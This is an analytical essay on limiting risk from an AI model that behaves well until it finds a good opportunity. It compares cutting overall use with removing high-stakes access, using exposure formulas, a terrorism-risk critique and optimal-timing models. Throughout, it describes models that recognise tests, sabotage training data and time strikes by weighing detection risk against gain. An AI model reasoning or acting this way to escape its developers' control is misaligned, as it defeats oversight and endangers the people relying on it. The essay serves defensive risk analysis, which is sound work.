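# Removing high-stakes access or reducing overall AI use: which lowers the risk from a model that waits for its opportunity

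## The two measures and the kinds of failure they are meant to prevent

The developer of an AI model often cannot be sure how the model will behave in every situation. Short of withdrawing the model, the developer has two ways to limit the harm it might do. One is to use the model less for everything. The other is to keep using it for most work but take away the particular jobs and powers with which it could cause a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. Both measures make the model less valuable to paying customers, because it does less work.

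The choice has become more pressing as developers have turned their models into agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects developers' own published figures. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. By November, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that the company merged into its codebase.

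The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, names three conditions that must hold before an AI system could escape human control: sufficient capability, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Using a model less and removing its high-stakes access both change the deployment environment but leave the model's capability and propensity unchanged.

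### Random failures and models that wait for an opportunity

"Misalignment" has a wide meaning and a narrow one. In the wide sense, used in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, a system is misaligned whenever its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended, even if it only advises someone to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic. In the narrow sense, a misaligned model pursues, at least sometimes, aims that its developers and users would reject. A model can acquire such an aim without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Words like "aim" and "wait" describe a pattern in what a model does and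 don't imply that it has experiences.

Many AI failures involve no aim. A random failure is a harmful error whose chance of occurring on a task does not depend on what the model could gain from it. For example, an agent misreads a file name and deletes the wrong folder, or a chatbot invents a drug dose. Random failures in this sense can be repeatable. Users of GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, found that when they asked about one odd string of characters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead, though it had nothing to gain from the error. Such failures occur roughly in proportion to use, so a developer who runs a model on a million tasks sees many of them, learns how common they are, and can train against them.

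An opportunity-seeking model is a misaligned model that behaves well until it judges that acting on its own aims is likely enough to succeed. It responds to opportunity quality, meaning how attractive a situation is to it, given the chance of success, the gain and the risk of getting caught. Such a model would correct the date format on an invoice when asked, because sabotage would gain it nothing and might expose it. It might behave quite differently if asked to rewrite the software that records what AI agents do. Whether any model now in use fits this description is an open question, and not every misaligned model would be so patient. One early chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them. Misbehaviour of that kind comes to light quickly because, like random failures, it happens in ordinary use.

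A patient model can keep a spotless record for a long time. Good conduct on ten thousand invoices rules out a model that would sabotage invoices, but it does very little to distinguish a well-aligned model from one waiting for a better opportunity, since both would have handled the invoices the same way. The record might even become more reassuring until the model gets its first good opportunity.

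Deliberate testing helps less than one would hope, because a model that recognises a test has little reason to seize the advantage it seems to offer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models now regularly recognise tests. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned, including one named "Hacker-Opus". Passing those evaluations therefore provided little reassurance, though this is not evidence that the production models were misaligned.

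There is some evidence that random failures are the larger problem. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about science, general knowledge, coding and AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. They split each model's errors into a part that stayed the same across attempts and a part that varied. On every task and frontier model they measured, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. They infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

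That is a good reason to expect accidents from agents on long tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about models that wait for an opportunity. The systems in the study all date from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family). A bigger problem is that the method counts errors, and such a model has no reason to make deliberate errors on a chemistry exam, so its misbehaviour would be missing from the sample.

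### What an agent can reach, and what it may do

If the danger lies in particular situations, a developer needs terms to describe them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) defines the three main ones.

Suppose a cloud-computing company, whose machines run software for hospitals and banks, uses an AI coding agent to maintain its systems. The agent's deployment context is the use the company puts it to and the environment it runs in. Here, the agent fixes faults and releases updates on the production systems, the live machines that customers depend on. The agent's affordances are the resources and means of affecting the world available to it. It has a code repository, a command line, an internet connection and a password for the production systems. Its permissions set what it may do with those affordances. For instance, it may read customers' data but not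 delete it, and it may release an update without an engineer's approval.

Affordances and permissions are easy to confuse because an agent usually needs both to act. An agent with authority to release updates but no route to the production machines cannot release anything. An agent with the route but not the authority cannot either, provided that software enforces the restriction. If the restriction is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, it depends on the agent's willingness to follow it, and that willingness is in doubt.

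A system's context includes both its use and its environment. Stix and colleagues compare two systems in the same military. One transliterates archival documents and the other takes part in targeting weapons, and only the second could do severe harm if it malfunctioned. A developer who labelled the whole environment dangerous would lose the archive work with no gain in safety.

### High stakes and low stakes

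A task is high-stakes if a single action, or a few, could cause or enable catastrophic harm. For the cloud company's agent, sending an untested update to every production machine at once might qualify, but tidying the company's internal documentation would not.

The contrast comes mainly from *Low stakes alignment*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. "Long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the model. Mistakes are tolerable in such a situation because, although the model may behave badly for a while when it encounters something new, developers can retrain it on what happened and change its behaviour before anything irreversible occurs.

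More exactly, the condition depends on two quantities, the most damage any single decision could do and the number of decisions the system makes before the developers can retrain it on the results. Multiplying them gives roughly the total damage the system could do before anyone corrects it. The situation is low-stakes if that total is small compared with everything of value at stake. Stakes therefore depend partly on the task and partly on the arrangements around it. The cloud company's update becomes far less dangerous if it goes first to a hundred test machines and an engineer can reverse it within the hour. A fast system with slow supervision can also stop being low-stakes, even if each of its decisions could do only modest damage.

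Christiano wanted to define a clean research problem, not to decide what an agent may access. He split alignment roughly into low stakes and "handling catastrophes", and admitted that he did not quite know how to formulate the second. His low-stakes condition also covers all the AI systems in the world together, requiring that none of them be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people. Applying it to individual tasks extends the idea beyond its original scope, but this seems reasonable.

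Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days and happens in tiny steps. AI systems could still do enormous damage there if people did not understand those steps. Someone who sorts tasks into high and low stakes therefore has to monitor the low-stakes ones too.

Some high-stakes tasks, such as filtering training data for a model's next version, look routine. A misaligned agent that did this for its own successor could pass its misalignment on to a more capable model, and it could hide what it had done if it also helped to evaluate that model. Pistillo and colleagues call this a misalignment cycle. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which the essay *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises, sets out eight routes from misalignment to catastrophe. Seven of them, including altered safety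 research, poisoned training data and a model that copies itself to outside computers, also run through the systems or research of an AI developer. The eighth is interference with decisions inside major governments.

### The two measures

Usage volume is the total number of queries or tasks people give a model in some period. A uniform reduction cuts usage volume equally across all kinds of task. For example, a developer might cap each customer's daily queries, admit fewer customers, or run 15,000 agents instead of 30,000. The model keeps all the tools and authority it had before.

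Real cuts would seldom be perfectly uniform. People with a daily quota tend to save it for the work they value most, which may well include the high-stakes tasks. A cap that halved total use could then leave AI use on those tasks almost unchanged. In this respect, assuming a uniform cut makes reducing overall use look more effective than it would be.

A targeted restriction removes chosen tasks, affordances, permissions or contexts while other use continues. The cloud company could bar its agent from the production systems but let it keep writing and testing code, which an engineer would release. An AI developer could keep its agents away from the training and evaluation of their successors while still using them for billing or the company website. Either firm could cut its agents off from the open internet and give them a stored copy of the documentation they need. CSIS suggests other restrictions,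 such as requiring human approval for consequential actions and limiting access to sensitive data. This approach is similar to least privilege, an old principle in security engineering that a system should get only the permissions its task requires.

Either measure would mean giving up useful work. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February 2026, so barring it from even that one area would be a heavy loss.

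Using a model less reduces one of Christiano's two quantities, the number of decisions the model makes before anyone can correct it. Taking away its high-stakes tasks reduces the other, the most damage any one decision can do. If a single decision could be catastrophic, halving the number of decisions still leaves the developer outside the low-stakes region.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the cloud company's agent does 1,000 tasks a day, ten of which involve production systems. Halving its use leaves 500 tasks, five of them in production. Barring it from production leaves 990 tasks, none of them in production. If every task were worth the same, halving use would lose half of the agent's useful work and barring it from production would lose one per cent, though the company may have bought the agent specifically for the production tasks. Halving use would also prevent about half of the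 agent's random failures, most of them minor, but a model waiting for a chance at the production systems would still get five chances a day.

Exposure is how often a system is in a position to cause a given harm. In the example, the agent's exposure is 1,000 tasks a day for a small slip, but it may be only ten for a catastrophe. A developer choosing between the measures wants the one that removes more catastrophic risk per unit of useful work given up. On these invented numbers, the targeted restriction is far better, but this conclusion assumes that the company knows which ten tasks are dangerous, that the restriction holds, and that a model deprived of its best opportunities does not settle for a worse one among the other 990.

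## How to calculate exposure by opportunity instead of by query

The simplest estimate of the risk from an AI model multiplies three numbers:

Risk = N × p × L

N is the number of tasks the model does in a year, p is the chance of a harmful failure on any one task, and L is the loss from a failure. Multiplying quantities like these is a common way to estimate risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the damage from people who use AI for cyberattacks. Its nine risk models are built from the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per attack.

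Suppose a model does 10 million tasks a year, 100 of them high-stakes, and fails at random on one task in a million. The developer should expect about ten failures a year, almost all on ordinary tasks. The chance that a high-stakes task goes wrong during the year is 100 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. Halving the model's use lowers that chance to 1 in 20,000, and cutting use by 90% lowers it to 1 in 100,000. The query-count formula therefore works well for random failures, and using the model less reduces their risk in proportion.

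Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a probability is ambiguous until someone defines the event it refers to. One failure per million tasks sounds negligible and ten failures a year does not, but they are the same rate for a model that performs ten million tasks a year. The EU's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm but prescribes no method of calculation. Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies left to choose their own method could practise "risk hacking", picking whichever measure puts their system in a lower risk class. A company could easily do this by averaging over all queries, because extra harmless queries lower the average risk without making the 100 dangerous tasks any safer.

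### A sum over classes of task

For an opportunity-seeking model there is no single p. Its chance of misbehaving is close to zero on an invoice and may be high on a handful of other tasks. The remedy is to sort the tasks into classes and give each class its own numbers:

Risk = m × (n₁ × a₁ × s₁ × L₁ + n₂ × a₂ × s₂ × L₂ + …)

Here n is the number of tasks in a class, a is the chance that the model acts on its own aims in a task of that class, s is the chance that it succeeds if it acts, and L is the loss if it succeeds. The factor m outside the bracket is the probability that the model is misaligned in this way. Random failures need a separate sum without m, because a well-aligned model also makes errors.

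The factor a accounts for opportunity quality. Exposure is then measured by the sum of n × a across all classes, instead of by the query count. This sum is the expected number of opportunities that the model would find good enough.

Suppose the model would find 5% of the high-stakes tasks good enough and none of the ordinary ones. Its exposure is then 100 × 0.05, or five opportunities a year, and the other 9,999,900 tasks drop out of the calculation. If the tasks are independent of one another in this respect, the chance that a year passes without any good opportunity is about e^(−5), where e is roughly 2.718. That comes to 0.7%, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%. (This is the Poisson approximation, which suits a large number of tasks that each have a small chance of qualifying. The exact figure for 100 tasks is 99.4%.)

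| Measure | Tasks removed | High-stakes tasks left | Good opportunities expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of a random high-stakes failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 5 | 99.3% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Halve all use | 5 million | 50 | 2.5 | 91.8% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Cut all use by 90% | 9 million | 10 | 0.5 | 39.3% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Remove 90 high-stakes tasks | 90 | 10 | 0.5 | 39.3% | 1 in 100,000 |
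| Remove 99 high-stakes tasks | 99 | 1 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The percentages assume that the model is misaligned and give the chance that it finds an opening it would take. The chance of an actual catastrophe is lower, because each percentage must be multiplied by m and by the chance that the attempt succeeds.

They also rest on a judgement about the kind of harm at issue. Halving all use halves the expected number of good opportunities, from 5 to 2.5. If each one led to a separate, limited loss, such as a theft of a few thousand dollars, halving use would also halve the expected damage, and the developer could keep counting queries. But a lasting loss of human control over AI systems can happen only once. After the first successful attempt, the other four opportunities add no further harm, so removing some of them lowers the risk very little.

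### Every copy has the same flaw

A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, but they all come from the same training, so if one is misaligned, they all are. Running 10 million tasks gives 10 million independent chances for a random failure, but only one chance that the model is misaligned. Hardware engineers have the same problem with systematic failures, which come from a fault in the design. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains that a backup part of the same design doesn't help, because both parts would fail in the same way.

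This is easy to get wrong in a risk model, and the error exaggerates the benefit of using the AI less. If the developer puts m at 1%, the mistake would be to give each high-stakes task an independent chance of 1% × 5%, or 1 in 2,000, of ending in sabotage. With 100 such tasks a year, the calculated chance of at least one act of sabotage would be 4.9%, and halving use would reduce it to 2.5%.

The model has a 99% chance of not being misaligned, in which case no amount of use leads to sabotage, and a 1% chance of being misaligned, in which case it will find about five good openings. The chance of at least one act is 1% × 99.3%, or 0.99%, and halving use lowers it only to 0.92%. Both calculations give an expected 0.05 acts a year, but the careless one makes the overall risk look about five times too high. It also makes halving use appear to remove half the risk, when the true figure is under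 8%.

Either measure can lower the risk only by shrinking the term in brackets. Neither changes m, though retraining might lower it and better evidence might lower the developer's estimate of it. With m at 1%, removing 99 of the 100 high-stakes tasks lowers the yearly chance of an attempt to about 1 in 2,000.

That is still higher than the 1 in 10,000 chance of a random high-stakes failure with no restriction. On these numbers, a developer who estimates m at above roughly 1 in 10,000 should expect deliberate attempts on the high-stakes tasks to be more likely than accidents.

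Opportunities can also occur together. Suppose the high-stakes tasks are normally well guarded, but there is a 5% chance that a misconfigured monitoring system leaves all 100 open for the year. The expected number of good opportunities is still five, but the chance of having any is only 5%. Removing 90 of the tasks leaves that chance at 5%, because the same misconfiguration would open the remaining ten, so removing tasks lowers the chance only if all 100 are removed.

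### How complete a restriction has to be

Cutting all use by 90% and removing 90 high-stakes tasks leave the same 39.3% chance of a good opportunity, but the uniform cut loses 9 million tasks instead of 90. High-stakes tasks may well be worth far more than ordinary ones, but the uniform cut also loses 90 of them, along with 8,999,910 ordinary tasks that the targeted restriction keeps. The uniform cut does reduce random failures of all kinds from about ten a year to one, which may be worth something but is too small a benefit for giving up nine-tenths of the model's work.

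The table shows that a targeted restriction does little until it is nearly complete. Removing the first of the 100 high-stakes tasks lowers the chance of a good opportunity by about 0.03 percentage points. Removing the last one lowers it by almost five points, around 140 times as much. A developer who removes half of the tasks still faces a 91.8% chance of a good opportunity.

The risk depends on how many high-stakes tasks remain, not on the percentage removed. If the model had 1,000 high-stakes tasks a year instead of 100, the developer should expect 50 good opportunities. A 90% cut of either kind would leave five, and the chance of at least one would be 99.3%, the same as with 100 tasks and no restrictions. To lower that chance to 4.9%, the developer would have to remove 999 of the 1,000 tasks. As companies give their agents more high-stakes work, a restriction that removes a fixed share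 of it reduces the risk less.

Overlooking a high-stakes task is therefore much worse than wrongly restricting an ordinary one. If the developer overlooks ten of the 100 high-stakes tasks, the chance of a good opportunity stays at 39.3% no matter how strictly it restricts the other 90. Wrongly restricting 100 ordinary tasks for every high-stakes one would remove only about 10,000 tasks, or 0.1% of the model's use. It therefore makes sense for the developer to restrict tasks when it is unsure whether they are high-stakes.

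Whether a task is high-stakes depends on what the agent could reach, which may be much more than the job requires. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) estimates the expected harm from an agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action, the severity of that action, and the "blast radius", meaning the records, accounts, systems or money within the agent's scope. The paper counts dormant permissions and unused tools as part of the blast radius, much as bank regulators count credit lines that customers have not yet drawn on. By that standard, an agent correcting a typo is doing a high-stakes task if it has the password to a bank's live payment system.

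Dormant permissions matter because the example has so far assumed that ordinary tasks offer no good opportunities, and even a very low rate of them would change the result. Suppose one ordinary task in 10 million contains a good opportunity, perhaps because someone left a password in a spreadsheet. Over 10 million tasks a year, that adds one expected opportunity. The chance of at least one would then be 63% a year, even after the developer had removed every high-stakes task. Halving the use of the model would lower that chance to 39%, so in this case reducing overall use would lower the risk.

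The remaining chance would fall to about 1% only if such accidents were as rare as one in a billion tasks. Developers couldn't measure a rate that low by testing, so they would have to make the accidents nearly impossible by keeping passwords and powerful tools out of the agent's reach during ordinary work. The rate could also change, since a model might lower its standards for an opportunity once good ones become scarce.

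### What quotas and prices remove

The table assumes a uniform cut, but users who face a quota or a higher price tend to protect the work they value most.

Many large companies set such limits in 2026 to save money, not for safety. Uber spent its annual AI budget in four months and then capped each employee at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Business Today's *AI is changing how you work*. IBTimes UK's *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis heard from more than 50 corporate customers and found that most now had AI budgets, some as low as $250 per employee per month. Some workers responded by doing early drafting and brainstorming in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which did not count against the budget, and saving paid services such as Claude and Codex for harder tasks.

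Managers are pushing in the same direction. An executive at the software company OpenText told Business Today that firms could send simple requests to cheaper models and reserve advanced ones for the tasks that need them. The Indian Express' *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* reports that Meta told its employees it wanted to spend less where the results would be as good or better.

If users tend to keep their high-stakes tasks when a quota makes them cut back, the quota lowers the risk much less than the table suggests. A quota that halved total use by removing only ordinary tasks would leave all 100 high-stakes tasks in place, so the chance of at least one good opportunity would stay at 99.3% instead of falling to 91.8%. If total use fell by 90% but users gave up only 20 of the high-stakes tasks, the model would still have four expected opportunities and a 98.2% chance of at least one,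 compared with 39.3% under a uniform cut.

This may not always hold, because high-stakes work isn't always demanding. Filtering the training data for a future model is high-stakes but tedious, and a manager short of money might well move it to a cheaper system. Budgets also usually limit tasks only indirectly, by limiting tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies charge. A meeting summary may use a few hundred tokens and the code for a new feature tens of thousands, so a worker trying to finish as many tasks as possible would give up the long agent runs first. Those runs probably include much of the high-stakes work. SemiAnalysis describes the opposite behaviour, but its account comes from conversations with customers, and nobody seems to have counted which tasks disappeared.

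### Exposure ratings in car safety

Rating exposure by situation is standard practice in the car industry. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, whether the people involved could avoid the harm, and exposure, which is how likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where a failure would be dangerous. Exposure runs from E0 ("incredible") to E4 ("high probability"). According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an E3 situation takes up 1% to 10% of operating time, and each class differs from the next by a factor of about ten. The three ratings together determine how rigorous the design must be, from A to D, the strictest.

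A US Federal Transit Administration study applies the method to automated driving on buses. It rates unwanted acceleration C when the fault is in adaptive cruise control, because the bus could hit a pedestrian at more than 30 miles an hour. The same fault gets only an A in an automatic parking system, which moves the bus slowly around yards with few people. An AI developer could likewise give the same coding agent a strict rating on live systems and a mild one in a test environment.

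The study also warns against averages. A typical car rarely encounters a steep hill, but a bus whose route includes one encounters it every day. Similarly, averaging an AI model's exposure over all its customers could hide a bank that uses the model only for large payments.

A dangerous situation usually needs several circumstances at once. In *A Scenario-Based Approach to Assess Exposure for ASIL Determination*, Czerny, Suchala and Runyon (2014) argue that tables of single situations, such as those in the standard's own guidance, can therefore overestimate or underestimate exposure, and they propose rating the combination instead. Doing so could improve on the 5% assumed in the example. A patient model may not act on its access to a live system unless it can also release a change without approval and predicts that hours will pass before anyone checks. A developer can use its logs to find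 how often those conditions occur together.

But the standard's treatment of rare situations does not carry over. Its definition of exposure concerns situations that are hazardous if they coincide with a failure. When failures happen at random, a rare situation is unlikely to coincide with one, so it gets a milder rating. In the example, only one task in 100,000 is high-stakes, so a literal reading would put exposure near the bottom of the scale. With an opportunity-seeking model, the situation itself prompts the misbehaviour, so its rarity is much less reassuring.

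The standard's rule about outside safeguards is worth keeping. Engineers may take credit for a safeguard only if no common failure would disable both the safeguard and the system it protects. A second copy of the same model monitoring the first would fail that test because both copies have whatever flaw m represents.

### Can a fixed probability describe an adversary?

The class-weighted formula assumes that someone can estimate a, the chance that the model acts, in advance. Risk analysts argued over this weakness long before AI agents existed.

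In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security used probabilistic risk assessment, a method based on studies of nuclear reactor accidents, to rank 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them. Analysts drew a tree of 17 stages, from how often terrorists would try to attack to whether anyone would detect the attack, and experts supplied a probability for every branch, including the terrorists' own decisions. A US National Research Council committee reviewed the work in 2008, and the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* presents its criticisms. If scientists discovered that one of the agents was far more effective than they had thought, the model's estimate of the damage would change, but its probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not. The committee concluded that the analysis should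 calculate the probabilities of an intelligent adversary's decisions instead of taking them as inputs.

A developer who holds *a* constant at 5% makes the same mistake. A more powerful permission raises *L*, the possible loss, and probably also makes the opportunity more attractive to the agent, so *a* should rise too.

The committee also doubted that analysts could assume an endless supply of equally promising attacks, because any detected attack would change all the probabilities. The same seems true of AI, since a developer that catches its model attempting sabotage will presumably restrict or withdraw the model. The formula is therefore best applied to the period before the first detected attempt.

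Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticize the product formula itself. They imagine an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. A patient attacker sets the threshold close to 1, waits longer and is more likely to succeed when it strikes. The attacker's patience therefore determines the probability that an attack succeeds, given that it occurs, so an analyst who doesn't know the threshold cannot say what that probability is.

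If a failed attempt gets the model withdrawn, only its first attempt matters, and multiplying a by s can put models in the wrong order of risk. In the running example, an impatient model might act on 20% of the high-stakes tasks and succeed half the time, while a patient one acts on 5% and succeeds 90% of the time. Both are almost certain to act at least once during the year, so the impatient model causes a catastrophe with a probability of about 50%, and the patient one with a probability of about 89%. Multiplying a by s instead gives 10% for the impatient model and 4.5% for the patient one, which makes the impatient model look more than twice as dangerous.

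Attackers can also investigate before they act. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. A defender who relies on those figures spends everything on stopping B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that it learns B will fail and tries A instead. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the same budget between the two saves 576,000. An AI agent that can read the code of the systems around it may likewise learn which opportunities would work, so a developer who guards only the most likely one would be making the same mistake as the defender.

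Records of past incidents can also mislead. In a hypothetical example from Brown and Cox, type B attacks are easier than type A attacks for both trained and untrained attackers. Trained attackers succeed 91% of the time with type B and 50% with type A, while untrained attackers succeed 10% of the time with type B and 5% with type A. Yet the combined records show type A succeeding 46% of the time and type B only 11%, because nearly all the trained attackers chose type A. Incident logs that mix weak and strong AI models could lead a developer to restrict the wrong tasks in the same way.

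Brown and Cox were answering an article by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who defended probabilistic assessment and called expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell and colleagues argued that all probabilities depend on what the assessor knows, so a probability for a terrorist's decision is the same kind of probability as one for an earthquake. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already take the terrorists' knowledge into account, and that toy examples do not show that the critics' own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox reply in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot account for knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

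Ezell and colleagues are right that one can assign a probability to an adversary's choice. Brown and Cox do it themselves when they calculate that the attacker will choose plan A 40% of the time. Brown and Cox's objection holds against probabilities that experts guess and then don't update, which is close to the position of the National Academies committee. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends supplementing event trees with models of an adversary that pursues its own objectives. One option is to model each terrorist decision in the tree as the choice that does the most expected damage. Another has the defender invest first, then assumes that the attacker sees the investment and picks the most damaging attack available.

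Some of the critique applies less strongly to AI. Brown and Cox's most striking examples involve an attacker who has read the defender's risk assessment and avoids the attacks it ranks highest. A model trained on its developer's published reports could conceivably do the same, but analysts don't need to assume it does. A developer can also run its model thousands of times in staged situations, which no one can do with a terrorist cell, though the results are less informative if the model recognises the staging. Terrorists exist, but m may be zero, so analysts who assume the worst about a model's behaviour still have to multiply the result by m to avoid overstating the danger.

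Brown and Cox advise the defender to write down the range of probabilities consistent with what it knows, rather than look for one correct probability, and to choose the defence whose worst result across that range is least bad. The example assumes that the model would find 5% of the high-stakes tasks good enough, but the developer has no firm basis for that figure. If the share were 20%, the chance of a good opportunity among ten remaining tasks would be 86% instead of 39%. If no high-stakes tasks remain, the developer doesn't need to know the share, but it still needs to know how often ordinary tasks contain openings by accident.

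## When a patient model would act, and what it does when opportunities disappear

The running example assumed that the model would find 5% of the high-stakes tasks good enough, however many the developer left in place. For a patient model, that percentage would probably change, because whether an opportunity is worth taking depends on what the model could expect to get by waiting for a better one. Both of the developer's measures change that expectation.

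### Saving a resource for the right moment

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied the same decision in national leaders. A government may have a double agent, a cracked code or a new weapon that its rival doesn't know about. Using the resource risks giving it away, so the government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important event. Axelrod proves that the best policy for this kind of problem is to let events pass until the stakes reach a certain threshold, and then act.

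A misaligned AI model would have a similar resource in its good standing, meaning its access and its developer's trust. It would probably lose both if an attempt at sabotage were discovered.

Axelrod illustrates the threshold with a dice game in which even a player with unlimited patience does worse by waiting too long. A player who stops at the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher yields $8.25, the best result available, while holding out for a six loses $3. These values fit a game in which the player wins twice the number on the die when stopping and loses the number shown on each roll passed up. A player who insists on a six passes up five rolls on average, losing about $15 to win $12.

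Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, apply the idea to governments that know of a secret weakness in another country's computers. They describe such a resource with two probabilities. Persistence (P) is the chance that it will still work next year if the government leaves it alone. Stealth (S) is the chance that it will still work next year if the government uses it now. The value of the resource is then

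V = q × G / (1 − dP + qd(P − S))

where q is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and d is a discount factor. They set d at 0.9, so a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain now.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, and Stealth is half of Persistence. If Persistence is 0.8, a government that waits for stakes of at least 3 has a resource worth 5.77, compared with 5.47 if it acts at the first chance. If Persistence is 0.4 or lower, the government should act at once, because the weakness will probably be gone next year. If Persistence is 1, it should wait for stakes of at least 4.

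Higher Stealth has the opposite effect, making a resource worth using at lower stakes. With Persistence fixed at 0.8, a resource with Stealth of 0.1 is worth saving for stakes of 3 or more, but one with Stealth of 0.8 is worth using every time, because using it makes it no less likely to survive. Rare, very large stakes also favour waiting. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, the best threshold with Persistence of 1 and Stealth of 0.5 rises from a roll of four to five.

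For an AI model, Persistence is the chance that the developer neither replaces nor retrains it in the coming period, and Stealth is the chance that it keeps its position after it acts. A model would have good reason to wait if it expected to stay in service, expected to lose everything if it were discovered, and might one day get much better access than it has now.

Axelrod and Iliev test their reasoning on four cases. Stuxnet, the computer worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, relied on four undiscovered software flaws at once. Any of them could have been discovered at any time, so its Persistence was low, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could. By contrast, China's near-monopoly on rare-earth exports would have remained a source of pressure for years if China had not used it. In 2010 China cut off supplies to Japan during a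 dispute over a detained fishing captain. Japan released the captain within three days, but Axelrod and Iliev judge that China acted far too early, because importing countries then invested in other sources and China could not make the same threat again.

Four cases interpreted in hindsight are weak evidence that governments follow the formula, and China's government did not follow it. An AI model might also misjudge when to act, either by acting too early or by waiting until the developer replaces it.

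### How the threshold responds when a developer cuts use

Economists use a closely related calculation for job search. An unemployed worker gets offers at random times and turns them down until one reaches the "reservation wage", the lowest that is worth accepting. For an AI model, let λ be the number of opportunities that arrive per year and r the yearly rate at which the model discounts the future, including the chance of replacement or detection before it acts. The model acts once, on the first opportunity whose quality w is at least w*. The best threshold satisfies

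r × w* = λ × (expected excess over w*)

The left side is what the model loses each year by turning down a gain of w* that it could have now. The right side is what it gains each year by waiting, which is the number of opportunities per year multiplied by the average amount by which each exceeds w*, counting zero for those that fall short. At the threshold the two sides are equal, and the model is indifferent between acting and waiting.

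The answer depends on how quality varies. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so that about 37% of opportunities exceed 1, 5% exceed 3 and 0.7% exceed 5. The expected excess is then e^(−w*), and the condition becomes w* × e^(w*) = λ/r. If λ/r is 1,000, w* is about 5.25. The model acts at a rate of λ × e^(−w*) per year. By the same equation, this equals r × w*, or about 5.25r.

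Suppose r consists only of replacement, which happens once a year on average. The model gets 1,000 opportunities a year and has an 84% chance (5.25/6.25) of acting before the developer replaces it.

Now the developer cuts use tenfold, to 100 opportunities a year. With a fixed threshold, the rate of acting would also fall tenfold. But a model that knows about the cut can no longer expect as good an opportunity as before, so it lowers its threshold to 3.39. Its rate of acting falls by only about 35%, from 5.25r to 3.39r, and it still has a 77% chance of acting before replacement. Halving use would lower the rate by just 11%.

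| Measure | Threshold | Acts per year (r = 1) | Chance of acting before replacement | Average quality of the strike | Expected gain to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.25 | 5.25 | 84% | 6.25 | 5.25 |
| Tenfold cut in use | 3.39 | 3.39 | 77% | 4.39 | 3.39 |
| Remove all opportunities above 3 | 2.69 | 18.2 | 95% | 2.84 | 2.69 |
| Both | 2.19 | 6.2 | 86% | 2.54 | 2.19 |
| Tenfold cut, unknown to the model | 5.25 | 0.52 | 34% | 6.25 | 2.15 |
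| Removal above 3, unknown to the model | 5.25 | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

The "acts per year" column gives a rate, since the model acts only once. In the last column, a model that the developer replaces before it acts counts as zero.

A tenfold cut in use has a larger effect on the size of the strike than on how often the model acts, which is what the 35% figure describes. Suppose only strikes above 5 are catastrophic. Before the cut, every strike the model would make is above 5, so the chance of a catastrophe is 84%. After the cut, the model usually settles for a smaller strike, and the chance falls to about 15%. If every strike above 3 is catastrophic, the cut lowers the chance only from 84% to 77%. Cutting use is therefore a much better safeguard when a catastrophe requires an exceptional opportunity than when an ordinary one is enough.

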